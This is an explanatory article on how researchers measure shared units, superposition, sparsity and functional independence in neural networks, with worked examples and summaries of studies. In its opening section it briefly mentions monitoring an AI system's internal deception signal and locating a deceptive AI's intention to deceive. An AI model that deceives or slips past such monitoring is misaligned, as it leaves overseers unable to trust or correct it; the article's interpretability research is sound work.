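# Measuring functional independence and overlap between learned representations in neural networks

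## What overlap and functional independence mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers until the outputs suit the task, but nobody assigns particular jobs to particular parts. The trained network may handle grammar, arithmetic and the names of cities with the same few thousand numbers per layer. Two such abilities are functionally independent if someone can alter or remove the parts of the network that serve one and leave the other working. Overlap is how much of the network the two abilities share. It is much easier to measure than functional independence, and researchers often cite low overlap as evidence of independence.

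People ask whether representations overlap partly because they want to edit networks. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, review methods that find the activations responsible for an unwanted concept in an image generator and multiply them by a negative number while it runs, and others that turn the neurons behind a bias up or down. Such an edit is useful only if its side effects are small. Similarly, an internal warning signal for deception is of little use for monitoring if it also changes with politeness. The question is also of scientific interest, and neuroscientists have long asked whether the brain's functions sit in specialised parts or spread across the whole. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare neuroscience with the study of neural networks, ask whether the representations of what is true and of an intention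 to deceive sit in particular parts of a deceptive AI system.

### Units, directions and subspaces

A unit is a part of a network whose activation (the number or numbers it produces for a given input) a researcher can read and change. Neurons are the smallest units in common use. Language models also have attention heads, which are larger components that move information from one word to another. Two representations can overlap when measured across neurons but be separate when measured across heads, or the reverse, so an overlap figure means little unless the reader knows which unit was used.

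If a layer has n neurons, its activations on one input form a list h = (h₁, …, hₙ), which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a line through this space. It can run along a single neuron's axis, but most directions mix many neurons in fixed proportions. Researchers generally suppose that a feature, such as positive sentiment, varies in strength along some direction u. They measure that strength by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of u and adding the products (the dot product h·u, with u scaled to length one). A subspace contains every point that can be reached by adding multiples of a few directions. For example, two directions span a plane.

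Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call a subspace basis-aligned when it consists of whole neurons. They point out that interpretable features often lie along directions that combine several neurons. A researcher can test neurons one at a time using only the network, but finding these directions requires an additional tool, such as a classifier trained on the activations. One explanation for why features lie along them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

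A representation is a pattern of activation that carries information about something and that later parts of the network can use. Correlation alone is therefore not enough. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) separate the same two requirements for the brain. They measure information as I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about a feature s that is removed by knowing the neural response r. They argue that no such statistic can establish use, because use is causal, and that the best evidence comes from direct intervention. For instance, when experimenters stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, the animals' reports of motion shifted towards the direction to which those neurons respond most strongly.

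Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink because nobody uses that information to navigate. Neural networks can also contain unused information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which a probe (a classifier trained to predict a feature from activations) finds information that by construction has no effect on the output.

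### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Researchers can also ablate a direction u by replacing the activation vector h with h − (h·u)u, which removes the component along u and leaves the components orthogonal to u unchanged. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In both methods, the effect is the difference between the outputs before and after the change.

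Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate patching on an image network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one module in the first block of layers with that module's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap in the second or third block also changed the answer, but in later blocks it did not.

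Patching can show what an activation contributes, whereas zeroing it shows only that something there matters. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three digits. Suppose it stores the sum of the first two at a certain location. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. If we copy in that location's activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If every such swap gives the predicted total, the activation there functions as the sum of the first two digits.

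### Four claims about separateness

Calling two representations separate can mean any of four things. The simplest is that they use different units. Researchers often measure this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units two sets share divided by the number of distinct units in the two sets combined. Two sets of ten units that share five score 5/15, or 0.33, and sets that share none score 0. Low scores can arise by chance when activations are sparse, meaning that only a small share of units is active on a given input.

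A different, geometric claim is that the directions of the two representations are at right angles. Moving the activations along one direction then leaves the reading along the other unchanged. At any other angle the reading shifts, which researchers call interference. In a numerical example in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), the error after an intervention was smaller the closer the features were to right angles. But a right angle prevents interference only at one layer, and later layers may combine the readings in any way. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to push behaviour one way. The vectors were nearly at right angles (the largest cosine was 0.086, where 0 is a right angle), but pushing one trait still moved others.

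Separateness can also mean that the things a network represents are statistically independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Pohl and colleagues express this as zero mutual information. Statistical independence is a property of the world or of a data set, and does not depend on the network. Distinct concepts can still be correlated, as hair length and gender are in the example from *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026). That paper proposes telling concepts apart by their distinct effects on what we observe. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) similarly defines variables as disentangled if one can change each independently of the rest, even when a common cause makes them correlate.

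Some statistical trace of separateness remains in such cases. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proves that if there is no causal link between two variables, then under a standard condition every value of one can occur with every value of the other, however rarely. For example, some men have long hair and some women have short hair.

Functional independence, the remaining claim, means that changing one representation leaves the function served by the other intact, and vice versa. Both directions matter because arithmetic might survive the loss of grammar in a network where grammar fails without arithmetic. Neuropsychologists look for the same two-way pattern in patients with brain damage and call it double dissociation. Functional independence is the only one of these claims that lets an engineer conclude that editing one ability will leave the other intact. It does not follow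 from different units, right angles and statistical independence, even when all three hold at once.

### Two small examples

Take a layer with two neurons and an input with two features, a and b, and let

h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Both neurons respond to both features, so the Jaccard index is 1, which means complete overlap. Suppose that later parts of the network read a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. With a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons' activations are 2.83 and 1.41, and the readings are 3 and 1. The reading along the direction (1, 1)/√2 is a, so ablating that direction subtracts a/√2 from each neuron. This leaves activations of b/√2 and −b/√2, or 0.71 and −0.71. The reading for a is now 0, and the reading for b is still 1. Similarly, ablating (1, −1)/√2 removes b and leaves a unchanged. The features are therefore functionally independent even though they share every unit.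 This holds whether or not a and b correlate in the data.

A researcher who ablated neurons would reach the opposite conclusion. Setting h₁ to zero changes the reading for a to (a − b)/2 and the reading for b to (b − a)/2, so the values 3 and 1 are read as 1 and −1. Both functions fail because the researcher chose to remove a neuron.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a related example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their two-neuron network returns true only if both inputs are true, and its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two. When the network runs on false and true, and the first neuron's activation is replaced with its value from a run on true and true, the network still returns false. It would return true if that neuron represented only the first input. Once the activations are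 rotated back by 20 degrees, each input has its own dimension and every swap gives the right answer. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues find the rotation by training. In the terms of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this is activation patching in a transformed basis.

In the other example, h₁ = a, h₂ = b, and the output is a × b. The features share no neuron, their directions are at right angles, and their values can be drawn independently. However, changing b by Δb changes the output by a × Δb, so the effect of b depends on a. If h₁ is set to zero, the output is zero whatever b is. A probe could still read b perfectly from h₂, but b no longer affects the output. Setting h₂ to zero removes the effect of a in the same way.

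Average-value ablation would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. If a averages 2, the output becomes 2b, which still varies with b but no longer equals the product. The true-and-true network behaves much like the product, even after the rotation that separates its inputs perfectly. If either dimension is held at 0, the answer is false regardless of the other's value.

### The same gap in trained networks

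In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that track separate concepts can also be changed independently in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and found that most features tracked a single concept. Next they set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the last layer to measure how much every concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the summed changes in the others. The score averaged 0.29 for one common kind of autoencoder in Pythia, and the best average for any kind was 0.84. A score below 1 means that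 the changes in the other concepts added up to more than the intended change, although many small changes can produce that total.

Interaction between features, as in the product example, does not explain these side effects. When Mueller and colleagues pushed two features at once, the change in a concept matched the sum of the separate changes almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). They call such features disjoint. Disjoint features can still spill over into each other's concepts. If a network scores one concept as a + 0.5b, the two contributions add, but pushing b still raises the score. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot establish independence by finding separate subspaces or separate circuits (small sets of connected units held responsible for a behaviour), and must compare the network's behaviour before and after an intervention. Although this conclusion requires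 only that spillover can happen, four concepts in artificial sentences are a narrow base for estimating how often it does, and the probes only stood in for the models' actual output.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, conflates several of the claims. Shi looked in three language models for one direction that separates moral questions framed by rules from those framed by consequences, and another that separates permissive from prohibitive judgements. Readings along the two directions were almost uncorrelated (below 0.04 in absolute value), which Shi describes as geometric orthogonality. But the correlation between readings depends on the set of questions and does not measure the angle between the directions, and Shi had balanced the questions so that framing and judgement were unrelated from the start. Shi also added the two directions in both orders, found that the order mattered less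 than it did for random pairs, and took this as consistent with "functionally independent computational pathways". That result is evidence about whether the features interact, but it does not rule out spillover, which can occur without interaction.

The tests that measure function more directly are less favourable. Ablating the directions had almost no selective effect, which Shi attributes to redundant copies elsewhere in the network. Steering along the framing direction also shifted the verdict. On rule-framed questions with a permissive answer, it changed the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.03, compared with 1.11 for steering along the judgement direction.

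## When theory predicts shared units and when separate ones

Two main theories explain why training might lead a network to use the same units for different things. In superposition, the network has more features to store than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. In efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, there are plenty of neurons but total activity must be kept low, and one shared neuron sometimes requires less activity than two separate ones. In both theories, whether units are shared depends largely on how often, if ever, the two things occur together.

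### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. To store three features in it, we can represent them with unit vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃ at 120 degrees to each other, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the layer's activation x is the sum of the vectors for the features present. A later layer reads feature i as ReLU(fᵢ·x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

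If only feature 1 is present, then x = f₁. The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each has a dot product of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the third has −1, so the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. The layer is then in the same state as when no feature is present, so no readout could distinguish the two cases, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

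How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present independently with probability p, a feature that is present occurs with at least one of the other two with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is about 2% at p = 0.01 and 75% at p = 0.5. The alternative to the triangle is to give two features an axis each and always estimate the third as its average, p. Summed over the three features, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p(1 − p) for the alternative. The triangle's error is about 65 times smaller at p = 0.01, equal at p = 1/3, and larger above that.

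Sparse features, which are seldom present, can share dimensions with few errors. If p is the probability that a feature is present, then at p = 0.01 a feature that is present is read correctly 98% of the time. The directions overlap just as much at p = 0.5, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by measuring angles alone.

The ReLU is essential because without it, a single feature would always produce readings of −0.5 for the other two. Shi and colleagues analyze a smaller case in which two features point in opposite directions along one line. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout approaches perfect accuracy, while the best linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network recovers accurately with a ReLU.

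The three features are still not functionally independent, even though they interfere little on typical inputs. Suppose only feature 2 is present and a researcher ablates the direction f₁. The activation changes from f₂ to f₂ + 0.5f₁, and the reading for feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.75. If the researcher instead adds f₁ to push the network towards feature 1, the reading for feature 2 falls to 0.5, just as if both features were present. Features 1 and 2 rarely occur together in sparse data, but this intervention produces their combined activation whenever feature 2 is present.

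### What small trained networks do

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can find such arrangements by itself. Their network compresses a list of n features, x, into m dimensions as h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The columns of W are the feature directions. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With 20 features, five dimensions and dense data, the network represented only the five most important features, each in its own dimension. With sparser data it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. In other runs, the feature directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

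Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting the training loss according to how many features are present. When features are very sparse, inputs with a single feature dominate. If that feature has the value 1, the loss on these inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks when the network stores a feature. The second is interference, and a term in it vanishes if the dot product is negative, or if a negative bias outweighs a small positive one. Overlap of this kind costs nothing as long as features come one at a time. Inputs with several features add the errors we saw in the triangle.

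The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, while features that always did were at right angles if there was room. The features that overlapped were therefore ones that would seldom interfere with each other in the data. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks, and that the neat shapes may be partly specific to their set-up.

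Networks can also share neurons when they compute new features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When training instead minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The data were sparse in both cases, so sparsity alone did not determine whether the network shared its neurons.

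Features at right angles can share neurons, so shared neurons are not proof of superposition. Sharing can also arise by accident. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and training can keep that arrangement even if there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues trace this explanation to work by Lecomte and others. They also report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the mixed neurons of a trained model.

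### Many features, and features that occur together

When there are thousands of features, many can be active together even if each one is rare, unlike in the three-feature example. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 present on an average input. Each feature occurs in only 0.5% of inputs, but it almost never occurs alone. Interference is then a sum of many small overlaps, which Guo and colleagues approximate as random noise. If a layer of 1,000 dimensions stored all 10,000 features, their formula would give this noise a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with an average feature value of 1.

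Guo and colleagues also found that narrow networks dropped some features entirely, although all were equally frequent and equally important. Wider networks stored more features, and at a critical width every feature had a direction. This width grows roughly in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once. Well above the critical width, the error is roughly proportional to E²/m, where m is the network's width. For a large layer, the number of features present at once relative to the layer's width is therefore more informative than the rarity of each feature.

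These networks learned from independent features, but the features of real text are correlated, which changes the effect of overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus. In its representation, "December" increases the readout for "Christmas", which is useful because the words tend to occur together. The directions for the twelve months form a circle, and no two are at right angles, but a linear readout still recovers the months with an R² of 0.98.

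The clearest case is "Beatles", which the network reconstructed with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary passages but near zero when the word was the only input. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU kept the reconstructed value low when related words appeared without it. This overlap is a functional dependence that appears on typical inputs, so an edit that removed the surnames of the band's members would probably also weaken the reconstruction of "Beatles".

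Prieto and colleagues saw more of this helpful overlap in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A network that filters out interference needs a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of features, while one that exploits correlations can work with a total roughly equal to the number of dimensions. Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In an 800-dimensional layer, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The set-up is deliberately simple, and a network that reconstructs word lists may not organise its features as a language model does.

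Since the same angle can be harmless, harmful or useful, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that combines geometry with use. For features i and j, their effective interference is

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ,

where ρ is the dot product of the two directions, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their values when they are. For two features in the triangle, this gives −0.5 × p² × 1, which is −0.00005 at p = 0.01 and −0.125 at p = 0.5. The three factors are worth reporting separately because frequent weak interactions and rare strong ones can have the same product. A negative value means that the two contributions partly cancel, and does not by itself show that behaviour suffers.

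Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Autoencoders with more tightly constrained weights had less overlap among features that were active together. Since all of them were trained on the same model's activations, some of the overlap that researchers find this way comes from the autoencoder's design.

### When an efficient code separates its sources

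Superposition occurs because dimensions are scarce. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, consider the case in which they are not. Their network has more neurons than variables to represent. They call these variables sources, and an example is an animal's position. The neurons' activities are z = W_in s + b_in, where s is the list of sources. No activity may be negative, and a linear readout with a bias, W_out z + b_out, must recover every source exactly. Among the codes that meet these conditions, the optimal one minimises

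⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

the average squared activity plus a cost on the weights. Dorrell and colleagues call a code modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

Whether mixing two sources in one neuron saves energy depends on the bias. The mixed neuron has activity w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, where b is just large enough to keep the lowest activity at zero. Two separate neurons would need biases b₁ and b₂. If the sources are uncorrelated and average zero, the mixed neuron uses less energy only if b² < b₁² + b₂². When w₁s₁ and w₂s₂ can reach their lowest values on the same input, b must equal b₁ + b₂, and the mixed neuron always uses more energy. When they never reach their lowest values together, a smaller bias is enough and mixing may save energy.

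The general theorem covers any number of sources, correlated or not. First shift each source so that it averages zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The optimal code is then modular if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ(wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes two or more sources. The minima run over the whole data set, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average product of two sources. Only the extremes and the pairwise correlations enter the condition, and λ drops out. A simpler condition is sufficient: if every pair of sources takes all four combinations of its extreme values, the optimal code is modular. These combinations are the corners of the pair's joint range.

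By the theorem, the optimal code for two uncorrelated sources that each range from −1 to 1 is modular exactly when the smallest convex shape around the data contains the unit circle. If all four corners occur, that shape is a square, which contains the circle. If the data consist only of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the shape is a diamond that does not contain the circle, so the optimal code mixes these sources even though they are uncorrelated. Missing corners do not always lead to mixing, because the circle still fits if the piece missing from each corner is small enough.

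### A correlated pair that separates and a pair that mixes

Two sources, a and b, are each on (1) or off (0). The table gives two possible data sets, with energy measured as average squared activity.

| | All corners occur | "Both on" never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 45% | 1/3 |
| Only a on | 5% | 1/3 |
| Only b on | 5% | 1/3 |
| Both on | 45% | 0 |
| Correlation of a and b | 0.8 | −0.5 |
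| Energy of two separate neurons, a and b | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the cheapest equal-weight mixed neuron | 1.10 | 0.33 |

In the first data set, the sources agree 90% of the time. The equal-weight mixture that uses the least energy is a neuron with activity 1 + a − b, which needs the bias of 1 because b is sometimes on without a. Its activity is 1 whenever the sources agree, so it uses more energy than two separate neurons. Every corner occurs in the data, so by the theorem no other mixture does better than the separate neurons either. The optimal code therefore represents a and b separately despite their strong correlation.

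In the second data set, the sources are less strongly correlated but are never on together. A neuron with activity 1 − a − b is active only when both are off, and it uses half the energy of two neurons that each encode one source. This neuron alone cannot recover both sources, so the table does not compare complete codes. Dorrell and colleagues prove that whenever such a neuron uses less energy than the separate pair, moving a small part of each source onto it lowers the total energy, so the optimal code is at least partly mixed.

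This agrees with the networks of Elhage and colleagues, which also made features share a dimension if they never occurred together. The two theories differ on features that rarely occur together. Because Dorrell and colleagues require exact recovery, a corner counts in full however rare it is. They also dropped that requirement in a test with four corners, one of which had a probability of 1%. With a heavy penalty on errors, the code was modular, but with a lighter one, the network stopped representing the rare corner accurately and mixed the sources. When some error is allowed, then, features that rarely occur together can share units, as they do in superposition.

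### Tests of the range condition

In the linear setting, Dorrell and colleagues generated many data sets and computed the optimal code for each. Their inequalities correctly predicted which codes were modular, while a standard measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not. In one data set, removing a single point changed the optimal code from modular to mixed.

The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, so experiments on them tested only its general trends. One network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Removing combinations of these two variables at the corners of their joint range made the hidden neurons mix the variables more. Adding correlations while keeping the full range had a smaller effect, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong. The same pattern appeared in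 a network that learned from realistic images and in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. However, the pixel network separated the two variables only when training included the non-negativity constraint and the energy costs.

Dorrell and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why two experiments on grid cells gave different results. Grid cells are neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex that are active at regularly spaced positions. In one experiment their patterns shifted towards rewards, mixing position with reward, and in the other they stayed purely spatial. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but the first fixed the possible reward sites for the day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred, while the second included periods with randomly placed rewards. Simulated networks stayed modular until every room they encountered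 had fixed reward sites. The explanation fits both results, but Dorrell and colleagues proposed it after the experiments, and the two studies may also have differed in other ways.

Some apparent overlap may come from a variable that the researcher did not measure. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each neuron encoded one object. When Dorrell and colleagues analysed the neurons as if only two of the objects existed, the neurons that encoded the third appeared to respond to both of the others.

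### How far large models depart from the assumptions

The range theorem requires non-negative activity. Neurons that apply a ReLU satisfy this, but many language models use activation functions whose outputs can be negative. The requirement also fails in the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Elhage and colleagues note that nothing in the architecture makes the stream's individual axes special, so there is no reason to expect features to align with them.

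The energy penalty matters even more, because language models are commonly trained with weight decay, which resembles the theorem's penalty on weights, but usually without a penalty on activity. Dorrell and colleagues show that, for a fixed strength of encoding, the weight penalty is lowest when sources are represented along directions at right angles, whether or not each source has its own neurons. In their setting, the preference for separate neurons comes entirely from the activity penalty. Weight decay alone would therefore give a reason to expect directions at right angles, but not separate units.

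The theorem also assumes that sources arrive separately, but a layer deep inside a network receives a mixture produced by earlier layers. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theorem to sources that arrive mixed in fixed proportions. If two sources arrive along overlapping directions, the penalty on weights favours encodings that overlap too. This can mix sources that would otherwise separate or, in some cases, do the reverse. Predicting whether two variables will share units therefore requires knowing how they reach the layer as well as their joint range. The paper also shows that it can be efficient to split a single variable between two neurons, one for high values and one for low, unless the variable is sparse. Neurons that are never active together may therefore encode the same variable.

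Superposition theory allows for more features than dimensions, which is probably more realistic for a language model. But its predictions depend on what the features are and how often they occur, and researchers have to estimate both in a trained model. Much of the large-scale evidence is indirect. For example, a toy model by Liu and others (2025), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, loss fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91 (± 0.04 in the exponent), close to the predicted exponent of 1. That analysis treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and examined only the final layer, which turns activations into predictions, so it does not show how features share the earlier layers.

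## Counting active and shared units

To find out whether a trained network shares units between two functions, researchers usually list the units that serve each function and count how many are on both lists. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how many units each function uses, so it helps to measure sparsity first. Two functions that each use half of a layer's units will probably share many of them, while two that each use 1% will share almost none, even if units are assigned at random.

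### Measures of sparsity

Suppose four units have activations (4, 0, 0, 0) on one input and (1, 1, 1, 1) on another. The total activation is the same, but on the first input a single unit accounts for all of it. The simplest way to measure this difference is to count the active units, meaning those with an activation above some threshold. With a threshold of zero, the counts are 1 and 4.

Neuroscientists often use the Treves–Rolls measure,

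a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n),

where rᵢ is the activation of unit i and n is the number of units. This is the square of the average activation divided by the average of the squares. Both patterns have an average of 1, but the average square is 4 for (4, 0, 0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1), so a is 0.25 and 1. If k units are equally active and the rest are silent, a equals k/n, so we can read it as the effective share of active units. As *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* points out, it works for graded activations as well as for units that are simply on or off. Low values mean high sparsity, which can be confusing, and *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a common rescaled version, (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n). This is 1 if only one unit is active and 0 if all are equally active.

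Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defines an index with the same range:

(√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1).

For (4, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the square root of the summed squares are both 4, so the index is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 4 and the square root of the summed squares is 2, so the index is (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0.

A pattern with one strong unit and several weak ones shows where the measures disagree:

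| | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units above zero | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Treves–Rolls a | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Rescaled Treves–Rolls | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Hoyer's index | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |

The last pattern is as dense as possible by the count, but close to the sparsest by the graded measures. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would reduce the count from 4 to 1. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, describe the same discrepancy and note that higher thresholds make a network look sparser. In networks whose units are rarely exactly zero, the number of active units depends almost entirely on the threshold.

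If no activation is negative, Hoyer's index equals √n(1 − √a)/(√n − 1), so the two graded measures always rank patterns of the same length in the same order. They can disagree when some activations are negative, as neuron activations can be in many language models. For example, the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) sums to zero, so a is 0, which is lower than for a single active unit, although all four units are equally active. Hoyer's index uses absolute values and correctly gives 0.

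The measures also respond differently to layer width. If we duplicate every unit, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0). The share of active units does not change and a is still 0.25, but Hoyer's index falls from 1 to 0.77. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests common measures against six criteria, and Hoyer's index fails only the one that requires a measure to stay the same after this kind of duplication. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the only measure in the comparison that meets all six.

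### Sparsity across units and across inputs

These formulas can measure the sparsity of all the units' activations on one input (population sparsity) or of one unit's activations on many inputs (lifetime sparsity). A network can be very sparse by one measure and not at all sparse by the other.

If a network responds to each of four inputs with (4, 0, 0, 0), its population sparsity is maximal on every input, but the one active unit responds equally to all four, so its lifetime sparsity is 0. Any two inputs activate the same set of units, so their Jaccard index is 1. If each input instead activates a different unit, population sparsity is unchanged, but each unit's lifetime sparsity is maximal and the Jaccard index between any two inputs is 0. High population sparsity therefore leads to low overlap only if the activity is spread over different units.

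Lifetime sparsity also depends on the choice of inputs. A neuron that responds only to French text would look selective in a multilingual collection and unselective in a French one. Changes in sparsity during training are hard to interpret. Zylberberg and DeWeese simulated a model of the visual cortex in which sparsity rose or fell during training depending on the starting values of its thresholds and connections. Both versions ended with similar sparsity and similar responses to images.

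### An early measure of overlap

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) proposed a measure of shared activity, "activation overlap", to study why networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new. It takes the smaller of each unit's activations in the two patterns and averages over units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

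French argued that overlap causes forgetting because training changes a connection more when the unit at its end is strongly active. If a new pattern strongly activates the same units as an old one, learning the new pattern alters the connections the old one depends on. To test this, he trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, taught it a twelfth, and counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. He compared ordinary training with a method that also slightly raised the activations of the k most active hidden units and lowered the others on each pass.

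After ordinary training, relearning took an average of 330 cycles over twenty runs. It took 81 cycles with k = 1, 53 with k = 2, 175 with k = 3 and 326 with k = 4. In general, relearning was faster when activation overlap was lower. French tentatively suggested choosing the smallest k that gives enough distinct combinations of units for all the inputs. Eight hidden units give only 8 single units but 28 pairs, so eleven associations need k = 2, which was also the value with the fastest relearning in the experiment.

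This is better evidence than a correlation, because French changed the representations and observed the effect on forgetting. But the method also changed how strongly units were active and which connections training altered, so it did not isolate the effect of overlap. Resistance to forgetting during further training also does not imply that the network would survive the removal of a unit.

Activation overlap is an imperfect measure of sharing because it also depends on sparsity. The pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) has an overlap of 0.25 with itself, which is less than the 0.3 between French's two different patterns. We can correct this by adding up the smaller of each unit's two activations and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. French's patterns then score 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and any pattern scores 1 with itself. For units that are either on or off, the corrected measure is the Jaccard index. Studies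 of small networks also use fractional task variance, a graded measure that compares how much a unit's activity varies within each of two tasks.

### Shared units and chance

The Jaccard index cannot reach 1 if the sets differ in size. If a set of 4 units lies entirely within a set of 10, the index is 4/10, or 0.4. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set instead, so it is 1 in this case. It is more useful for checking whether one function uses a subset of another's units, but it ignores the six units that only the larger set contains. Reporting both measures, along with the set sizes, distinguishes identical sets from a smaller set contained in a larger one.

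Both measures depend on how many units the sets contain. Suppose that each of two random sets holds a share p of a layer's units. A unit is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so for large sets the Jaccard index is about

p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p).

For a layer of 10,000 units, this gives:

| Share of units in each set | Units in each set | Shared by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
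|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

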